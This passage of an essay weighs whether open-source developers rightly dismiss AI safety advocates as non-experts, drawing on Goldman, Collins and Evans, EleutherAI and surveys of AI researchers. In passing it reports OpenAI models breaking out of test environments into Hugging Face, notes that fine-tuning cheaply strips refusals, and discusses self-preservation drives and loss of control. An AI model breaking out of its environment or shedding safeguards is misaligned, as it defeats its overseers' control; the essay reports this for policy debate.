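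In June 2024, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that few if any of the people drafting AI safety laws had a background in the subject. He argued that California's SB 1047 was mistaken in its definition of an AI model, which did not fit most models. Two days later, he explained in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (2024) that a committee of the state legislature had told him the wording came from another bill, whose drafters meant it for complete AI systems.

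Whether Howard was right depends on the bill's text and on how models work, not on his career. Legislators can also act on a complaint like this. Howard proposed replacing "model" with "system", although he admitted this small edit would greatly change the law's effect.

In an online argument, a developer may spot a real mistake, conclude that the advocate doesn't understand AI, and then say the advocate should keep quiet. Each step is less justified than the one before. A mistake about fine-tuning is a reason to trust the advocate less on fine-tuning, but it is very weak evidence about whether they are right about chip factories, and it doesn't take away their right to write to a senator.

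### Choosing between rival experts

Few legislators can train a model to find out who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson in this position can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at five things: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, qualified people's assessments of each (including formal credentials), what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

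LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini writes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. A legislator can't use credentials to choose between them, because all three have credentials about as good as the field can offer. Listening to "the people who built it" doesn't help either, because that describes all three.

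The arguments help a little more. Goldman thought a layperson could learn something from seeing which expert has answers to the other's objections, even without being able to check the answers. LeCun's jet engine analogy is an example. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. A legislator who knows nothing about neural networks can see that the analogy holds only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. People who fear losing control of AI think those failures may be too large. LeCun's further answer is that engineers can build a system that obeys fixed objectives by construction. The legislator can then ask whether anyone has done this with a powerful model.

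Counting how many people hold a view can mislead, because a hundred people who all took their view from one teacher add little to what the teacher said. Jeffries makes this criticism of the people who expect disaster, calling them a small "echo chamber". It also applies to an internet forum whose members mostly read one another, and to the July letter supporting open weights, since many of the companies that signed it sell chips or hosting.

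Goldman told laypeople to consider interests, and LeCun's remark about an agenda is evidence of that kind. But LeCun himself was working for Meta, which published the Llama models, when he called advocates naive, and he told TIME that the job coloured his opinion "to some extent". He has since founded his own AI company. An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

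Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Someone who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, anyone can check Howard's forecast of how soon a copy of GPT-2 would appear, or Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast of when open models would match Mythos at hacking. Nobody can build a record of correct forecasts of human extinction, so a layperson has to judge forecasters by smaller predictions and hope that the skill carries over.

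### The strongest version of the objection

A careful developer could put the objection like this.

1. Judging the risks of AI requires knowing how models work.
2. People get that knowledge by building models.
3. Most safety advocates have never built one.
4. So safety advocates should defer to people who have.

This is much better than an insult. It gives a reason for deference, and each premise can turn out true or false.

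The premise that judging risk requires knowing how models work is partly true. An advocate who thinks a model's refusals work like a lock on a door will propose the wrong law, because a user with the weights can often train the refusals away. But much of risk assessment requires other knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues' method, for example, also requires knowledge of the likely attackers and the existing defences. A police officer or a hospital's security team may know more about those than any developer.

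The share of advocates who have built a model will differ between a volunteer network such as PauseAI and a group of machine learning researchers. Some people who are worried about AI, such as Hinton and Bengio, have built models.

Shrinking a model to run on a home computer is a very different kind of building from training Kimi K3. If building confers authority, the people who train frontier models have the most of it, and hobbyists who make this objection should defer to them. That would include the frontier-company employees who asked the US government in July for tools to pace AI development. A hobbyist might answer that these employees have commercial motives or picked up their fears from one another. That may be so, but the hobbyist is then judging people by their interests and independence, as Goldman advised, rather than by what they have built.

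Deferring to builders also gives power to the companies that open-source developers trust least. Howard warned in 2023 that officials without a deep understanding of AI "have little choice but to defer to industry". He quoted Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford, who imagined the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that banks should write their own rules because finance was too complicated for lawmakers. Howard proposed teaching officials more and consulting experts from every relevant field, along with the people affected.

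### Learning a field without working in it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans help most in testing the premise that knowledge comes from building. Their paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough skill to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do the work and to analyse what they are doing. Collins and Evans took the distinction from their own profession, where sociologists who study physicists spend years learning to follow the physics but hardly any ever run an experiment.

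In AI, the people who trained GPT-NeoX-20B had contributory expertise. A policy analyst with interactional expertise could not have trained it, but can read a developer's report and find the weak point. For example, an analyst reading Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro would ask whether the company had removed the hacking material only from the later stage of training or from the original model's training too. Asking that question doesn't require having trained a model, so the premise is too strong.

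Interactional expertise is still hard to get. It comes from long contact with specialists, not from reading summaries alone, and Collins and Evans admit that some of their colleagues failed to learn enough about certain sciences to study them properly. Summaries can even make readers overconfident. Collins and Evans observe that people at some distance from a scientific dispute tend to be more certain about it than the scientists at its centre, because journals and news reports leave out unresolved questions.

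This supports part of the developers' complaint. An advocate who has learned about AI only from podcasts may well be more confident than the researchers who appear on them. A hobbyist can also be overconfident in the other direction, concluding that no model could help a bioterrorist because the one on their home computer gives poor answers about chemistry.

A conversation is therefore a better test of an advocate than a list of past jobs. A developer can ask what fine-tuning changes, why a model with open weights can't rely on filters, or what a benchmark score doesn't measure, and can tell within a few minutes whether the answers make sense. The test is free and open to anyone. It only measures whether someone understands models, though, and advocates could fairly ask developers similar questions about how outbreaks spread.

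Collins and Evans's argument also gives the open-source community a strong claim to be heard. They discuss Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the ground. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans consider the farmers experts without certification and reject the term "lay experts" for them.

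Many people who run models at home are in a similar position. They know how soon copies without safeguards appear after a release, which models people really use, and how much skill it takes to alter one. Officials who listened only to professors and companies would miss much of this. But the farmers' expertise about sheep on those hills did not make them authorities on nuclear reactors.

### Experts who leave their field

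The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for cases where people competent in one field pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. The usual example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* recounts his case. Collins and Evans go further, holding that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism and should count as ordinary citizens there.

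Trespassing is hard to avoid when a question draws on several fields, and Ballantyne thinks many important questions do. In the TIME interview, LeCun dismissed disinformation, cyberattacks and lethal pathogens together as plots for a James Bond villain. His one good piece of evidence was that open models had been around for several years without large-scale misuse of this kind. But whether a better model would help someone make a pathogen is mostly a question for biologists, and LeCun won his Turing Award for work on neural networks.

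LeCun applied this principle to others in 2026. When asked about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, he blamed badly designed test environments and told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, building the most powerful models has not taught companies how to contain them. His claim is a serious problem for the premise that knowledge of the risks comes from building, and he is one of the best-qualified critics of safety advocates.

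Safety advocates trespass as well. Ryan Greenblatt did so when he guessed how many competent people would try to start a pandemic, but he openly said the guess was uncertain. That is close to Ballantyne's advice to be more modest about questions that cross fields and to work more with people from the other field. Levy and Varley take a more permissive view in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers think, as long as the trespasser has relevant skills and a good sense of whom to defer to and when.

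The blogger Noah Smith raised an objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* by asking who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. AI risk is a young subject, and several groups claim expertise in it. A developer may say that nobody should discuss it without having trained a model, and an advocate may say that nobody should dismiss it without having read years of writing on how to control advanced AI. Each rule admits the people who propose it, and no neutral committee exists to decide between them. The boundaries are much clearer for narrower questions, such as those about viruses, where almost everyone accepts that virologists have expertise.

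### Dividing up the question of release

Suppose a company has to decide whether to publish the weights of a model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The decision involves at least five questions, and different people are best placed to answer each one.

| Part | What someone has to find out | Who knows most | Where a hobbyist who fine-tunes models stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Can users remove the safeguards or restore filtered knowledge, and at what cost? | People who train and fine-tune models | An expert on cheap methods and small models, less so on frontier training |
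| Biology | Would the model get someone past the steps where they would otherwise fail? | Virologists and biosecurity researchers | A citizen |
| Computer security | Can the model break into real networks, and can defenders repair the flaws first? | Security testers and people who maintain software | A citizen, unless they also do this work |
| Law | Whom would a rule bind, and would it survive in court? | Lawyers and legislative staff | Useful for spotting words that don't fit how models work |
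| Values | How much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should bear it? | Nobody has special authority | One citizen among many, with a personal stake |

Hobbyists may know things about training that a virologist or a senator does not. Howard's article on SB 1047 describes Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose makers had tuned it to give the official line on subjects such as Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Someone else fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and it then gave quite different answers, including an estimate that China had detained a million or more people. People who fine-tune models as a hobby were among the first to know that so little training can change behavior the developer built in. Any law that relies on a developer's built-in refusals has to account for this.

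Getting a trustworthy assessment of what a language model knows about viruses takes both a virologist and someone experienced in testing language models. The virologist can tell whether an answer would help anyone or only repeats what is in every textbook. But O'Brien and colleagues had to repair a biology test that rewarded models for always choosing the longest answer. A virologist could check every fact in that test and still miss the flaw, which someone used to testing language models would know to look for.

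Computer security is closer to the developers' own work, and some of them are experts on it. Salvatore Sanfilippo knows from maintaining Redis what volunteers can fix in time. But writing software does not by itself teach someone how to attack a company network. The best evidence on what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do came from the AI Security Institute, which tests models that others develop.

An engineer's confidence is most likely to mislead on questions of law. Howard argued that SB 1047 would probably not cover a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been adapted to a task. He thought a court would need "a very broad and creative interpretation" to include it. Howard is an expert on how base models work, but it takes a lawyer to judge how a court would read the words "influence physical or virtual environments" in a law that the legislature plainly wrote for large models.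 A lawyer who guessed at the price of fine-tuning a model would also be outside their field.

Howard began his formal comment on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), by listing his qualifications, including a widely used software library for training models and a free course with more than 5 million views. These are excellent reasons to believe what he says about training. But the title's two predictions also depend on how companies respond to legal risk and how criminals behave, and his qualifications are much weaker evidence of expertise on those subjects.

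### The part that no expert can settle

After the specialists have reported, somebody still has to decide whether the benefits are worth the danger. Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate this decision from the technical work. In it, London financiers buy all the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers gain an owner's right to a say, but the farmers still have all the knowledge. A person can therefore have either the right to a say or expertise without the other.

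A citizen who has never heard of fine-tuning could die in a pandemic that a model helped to start. That gives the citizen a claim to be consulted that doesn't depend on understanding AI. The hobbyist has a similar claim, because a ban on open weights would take away something they use every day. The dissident in Gladstein's essay has one too. None of the three can settle the matter by appealing to their own knowledge.

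Howard accepts this more fully than many people who repeat his criticisms. He wrote that SB 1047 forced a choice between more control, which would limit access to a few companies, and more access, which would let both good and bad people make full use of the technology. He called this "a values issue" and declined to give his own opinion because it "really doesn't matter". A year earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), he and his co-authors, a philosopher and a researcher on AI's effects on society, said the danger of extinction was getting too much attention. They also wanted the public to decide whether anyone should build such systems, and asked whether a democratic majority for doing so existed anywhere. An open-source developer can agree with all of this and still vote against every limit on AI.

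The public's right to weigh risks doesn't include a right to decide facts by vote. Collins and Evans describe two public demonstrations from 1984. In Britain, the electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for carrying nuclear waste, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails might have made the damage worse. In California, officials crashed an airliner carrying fuel meant to burn less fiercely. Viewers saw a huge fire and newspapers called the fuel a failure, but specialists thought some passengers could have escaped.

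A clip of a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon can mislead viewers because it doesn't show whether the instructions would work. A clip of a chatbot refusing can also mislead them, because the model might comply after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Both advocates and developers share such clips, and anyone who knows how to test a model properly has good reason to object.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

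The sociologist Steven Epstein described in 1995 how people without scientific training changed American medical research. In the 1980s, AIDS patients and their supporters objected to how researchers tested new drugs. Many trials gave some patients a placebo, and many barred participants from taking other medicines. Patients who feared for their lives sometimes shared pills or secretly took forbidden drugs, which spoiled the data. Activists argued that desperate people would not follow the trials' rules, and that looser rules would give more reliable results.

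By the early 1990s activists had seats on the committees that planned the government's trials. They got there partly by protesting and partly by learning enough virology, immunology and statistics to argue with researchers in the researchers' own terms. Collins and Evans treat this as a clear case of acquiring interactional expertise, and note that the scientists did not let the activists into their discussions until the activists had it. Collins and Evans think the researchers should have listened sooner, perhaps through someone who could translate between the two groups.

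If the activists had accepted the argument for deference, they would have left trial design to the people who ran trials. That would have been a mistake, because the activists knew something important that the researchers did not. But their example also shows that "learn the subject first" is good advice. Safety advocates who want developers to take them seriously could do what the activists did, and some have.

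The comparison is imperfect because AIDS activists had lived with the disease and the trials, while no one has lived with the future systems that worry safety advocates most. In this respect, women whose faces appear in deepfake pornography resemble the activists more closely than PauseAI volunteers do. Open-source developers also resemble the activists, since they know from experience what the rules would do to their work. They want something similar to what the activists demanded, which was faster access to a new technology while officials urged caution. Epstein also found that mastering the science had a drawback, because the activists who did so grew apart from those who had not, and it became less clear whom they spoke for.

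### What a test of credentials would have done to EleutherAI

EleutherAI is an even harder case for anyone who wants to exclude people without qualifications. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that the group's early members mostly came from outside academic machine learning. They were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the chat server and call themselves a member. Less than two years later, the group published the record-sized GPT-NeoX-20B.

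A rule that only people with machine learning credentials should be taken seriously would have excluded most of EleutherAI in July 2020, along with most safety advocates. Some people belonged to both groups, since EleutherAI had worked on AI risks from the start.

A defender of the objection can reply that EleutherAI's members proved themselves by building models, and that safety advocates should have to do the same. This standard is better than credentials and fits the open-source tradition of judging people by their work, but it counts only one kind of work. People can also contribute to the debate over releasing models by finding a loophole in a bill or showing that a test of dangerous biology is broken.

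The standard is also easier to meet than people who use it seem to expect. Phang and colleagues report that newcomers with little computer science and no research experience sometimes became core contributors, or led projects, within weeks. They were describing their own organisation, they call the evidence anecdotal, and they don't say how many newcomers tried and gave up. But if a determined beginner can start doing useful work on language models within weeks, an advocate who "has never fine-tuned a model" could learn to do it over a summer. This would improve the advocate's understanding of models but teach them nothing about viruses.

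## Who the advocates are and what specialists believe

Some safety advocates trained language models before they began to campaign, while others have no technical background. How well the objection that advocates are not experts holds therefore depends on which advocates a developer has in mind.

### From Turing Award winners to a television producer

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI could threaten human survival. Yoshua Bengio said that year that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that argues for a halt. In October 2025 both signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. People can object to that proposal on many grounds, but Hinton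 and Bengio are both experts on neural networks.

Open-source developers have a harder time dismissing Connor Leahy as an outsider, because he comes from their community. He trained a copy of GPT-2 as a student and co-founded EleutherAI, which argued in 2021 for replicating GPT-3 in the open. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company. He signed the pause letter of March 2023 and has since campaigned for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. His position may have changed less than it seems, since EleutherAI said in 2021 that it would not release a vastly larger model whose abilities nobody could predict.

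Leo Gao, another of the three founders of EleutherAI, the best-known open-source AI collective, now works at OpenAI. In July 2026 he wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", where AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. He thought people would have to coordinate a slowdown to survive it. At least two of EleutherAI's founders therefore now favour slowing down.

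Maxime Fournes of PauseAI used to be an AI engineer. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, spent decades in television and video production. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that until a couple of years ago he "didn't know anything about AI", and joked that editing in Adobe Premiere was the limit of his technical skill.

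PauseAI writes in its FAQ that many of its members are involved in AI development, but gives no number. Nobody seems to have counted how many volunteers across the movement have trained or fine-tuned a model. The advocates a developer argues with online may well be mostly people who have done neither. Even so, a developer who wants to rebut the case for a slowdown has to answer Gao's version of it as well as the arguments in forum threads.

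### What 1,324 employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) build frontier models or work for the companies that do. They say that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up development until people can no longer understand or control the results. Society may then need to slow development to gain time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

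The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they name no particular tool. Willison reports 1,324 signatures as of 2 August. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, but also people who don't train models, such as a recruiter, a labour economist and an account executive.

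The signatories are also a small share of the companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz relays an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement or never seen it.

The statement seriously weakens the premise that people who worry about advanced AI have never built any. A developer can fairly reply that asking for tools is much milder than campaigning for a pause, and that most signatories aren't advocates in PauseAI's sense. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed and wrote that she was "not in favor of stopping", while a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants far stricter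 limits, complained that the wording understated how likely experts think a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it let people with different views sign. Because their views differ, an advocate can't count all 1,324 signatories as supporters of a pause.

The signatories also say nothing about open weights. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that OpenAI endorsed the statement days after signing the letter in favour of open models. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want developers to publish today's weights and also want a way to slow automated research. OpenAI even said it hoped to develop the tools with "the open-source community". But if governments used such tools to slow frontier development, the models that hobbyists later download would probably improve more slowly too.

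Critics can say that insiders gain from slowing their rivals, and an agreed pace would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began. But it would also hold back the growth that makes employees' shares valuable, so self-interest doesn't clearly explain the signatures.

Some insiders have since gone further. Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of training research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many senior people speak more cautiously in the press than in private. If he is right, public statements understate the concern inside the companies, but his statement is one person's account of private conversations. Days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction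 warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback and who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

Statements like these come from people who chose to speak, but surveys reach some of the others. In a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts who know more about safety research are more worried. He emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and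 9% were safety researchers.

Field first asked how well respondents knew four concepts from machine learning and four from safety research. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. He then asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" in the table means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

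| Statement | Agree, all | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
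| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

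A large majority of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, but more than two in five thought people exaggerate the danger, so some evidently believed both. Among all respondents, 51% wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, 42% wanted it eventually but not soon, and 7% wanted it never to arrive.

Many respondents didn't know the safety literature. Sixty-three percent had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had heard it but knew no more, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about technical machine learning concepts than the academics did, which slightly supports the developers' complaint.

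Respondents who knew more of the safety concepts tended to be less dismissive of the risks. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was −0.23, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (the correlation squared). The correlation between familiarity and agreeing that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09.

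A handful of people could have produced much of the link. The safety researchers' averages in the table are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered this part. If those seven scored 3.5 out of 4 on familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged 1.1, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

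Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Nor does knowing a field's vocabulary show that the field is right, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do and are more likely to believe in astrology.

Field did run an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and then repeated the nine statements. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that sceptics will change their minds once someone explains the concepts to them.

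### What larger surveys found

In 2023 AI Impacts, the group where Katja Grace works, ran the most quoted survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One version of its question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

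Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may over-represent junior people and people keen to be heard.

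University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. Asked in an open question what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was deliberate misuse, at 10.6%. In the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

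The UCL result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts one, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Adding all four gives up to 10.4%, about the same as deliberate misuse. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could fall into up to three categories.

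Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among all respondents, 29% wanted this and about 40% did not.

Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This can't establish a trend from UCL's 40%, because someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. But other recent evidence also suggests growing concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in late 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe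 and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

### Who answers, and who asks

Only about 5% of the people UCL invited completed its survey, and about 10% answered Field's. Surveys with so few replies can easily miss the majority opinion. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because both worried people and people annoyed by the worrying have a reason to reply.

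Career choice may also bias researchers' estimates. PauseAI's FAQ says that safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 30% on average, but warns that people may enter the field because they are already worried. It adds that AI researchers in general may have chosen their work because they expect AI to be beneficial. Both warnings are sensible, and PauseAI includes the first even though it weakens the group's own case.

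The audience at a public Harvard University event on AI's risk to human survival was an extreme case of self-selection. Before the event began, their average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Neither people who attend such an event nor regulars in a forum for running models at home are typical.

Survey designers also have views. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL criticise AI Impacts for focusing on existential risk and for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, but they conclude that policymakers should concentrate on present harms rather than speculate about future ones. AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction, and the UCL team asked for a single greatest worry. Each question was likely to produce a figure that suited the people asking it.

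PauseAI's FAQ gives the general researchers' figures as a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. This is accurate for the question about the next 100 years, for which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%. The FAQ then asks whether readers would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. The median would be the fairer number to use, since half of the researchers said 5% or less, but the argument still holds because few people would board at 5% either. The comparison is also weak because aircraft engineers can estimate the risk from tests and crash records, while AI researchers have no comparable evidence about extinction.

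*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* overstates the evidence further by asserting a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the other 62% gave a lower figure. The survey shows that a large minority of specialists are seriously worried, which is remarkable for any technology, but it does not show a consensus.

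### What researchers think about open release

A specialist who fears advanced AI may still want its weights published. Most of the researchers in UCL's survey agreed with open-source developers on the general principle that advanced AI models should be open source, and most thought industry had too much influence over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source", so respondents may have meant anything from published weights to full replicability.

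Experts answer differently when a question mentions danger. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 51 experts to rate possible company practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most strongly agreed with "No unsafe open-sourcing", which had a median of 2 and a mean of 1.25. But opinions on it varied far more than opinions on assessing risks before deployment, which had a mean of 1.90. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found strong support for reviewing work for possible harms before publication.

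Someone who supports openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous models, can agree with all of this. None of the three surveys included a question about how dangerous a model must be to qualify as an exception. They also took place before open models could attack simulated company networks, so they can't show what specialists would say about releasing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Scientists or a mass movement

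Advocates disagree about who should make their case. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that their best assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. People will rally against data centres or for child safety, but laws on those subjects may do nothing to prevent extinction. Leicht fears that a movement that took up every issue would eventually drop the risk its founders cared about most.

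Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, considers the experts-first approach a refusal to do politics. He argues that Congress will pass something about AI and that whoever has organised voters will shape it. The experts-first approach has left advocates with few people to mobilise. A march past AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, while a pro-AI political fund had reported raising more than $75 million.

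The potential audience is much larger. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A broad movement would have to begin with jobs, surveillance and children, as McCoy and Sherman want. Sherman calls these "side roads" to the subject that worries him most.

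Leading with scientists has another drawback, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing group METR, compared the situation to one in which people who feared climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Open-source developers already suspect that safety rules serve those AI companies, and a chief scientist's signature may confirm the suspicion. Scientists can also be condescending. The UCL team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that AI researchers tend to attribute the public's doubts to ignorance, and would rather involve the public in how people use AI than in what researchers build.

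A mass movement can't choose everyone who speaks for it. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public outreach and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant shutting them down. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol bomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning did not produce a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, but opponents could still use the arrest against every other volunteer.

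A broad movement starts at a disadvantage with open-source developers. The non-expert objection applies to each new volunteer without technical training, and one confused post about fine-tuning can reach more people than Gao's warning. PauseAI could send members who have run and modified models to argue in developers' forums. A parent or an office worker would do better speaking to a legislator about how AI is affecting their family or job, which they can know without having trained a model.

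## How the technical claims of both sides have held up

Safety advocates and open-source developers both made technical claims about AI in 2023, and some of these can now be checked against events, regardless of who made them. The best-documented dispute is over whether open models would help people make biological weapons.

### A missing control group

In *Propaganda or Science* (November 2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model tells people anything they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and that missing information is what stops them from making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in equipment and practical work, a model can remove at most 0.1% of it.

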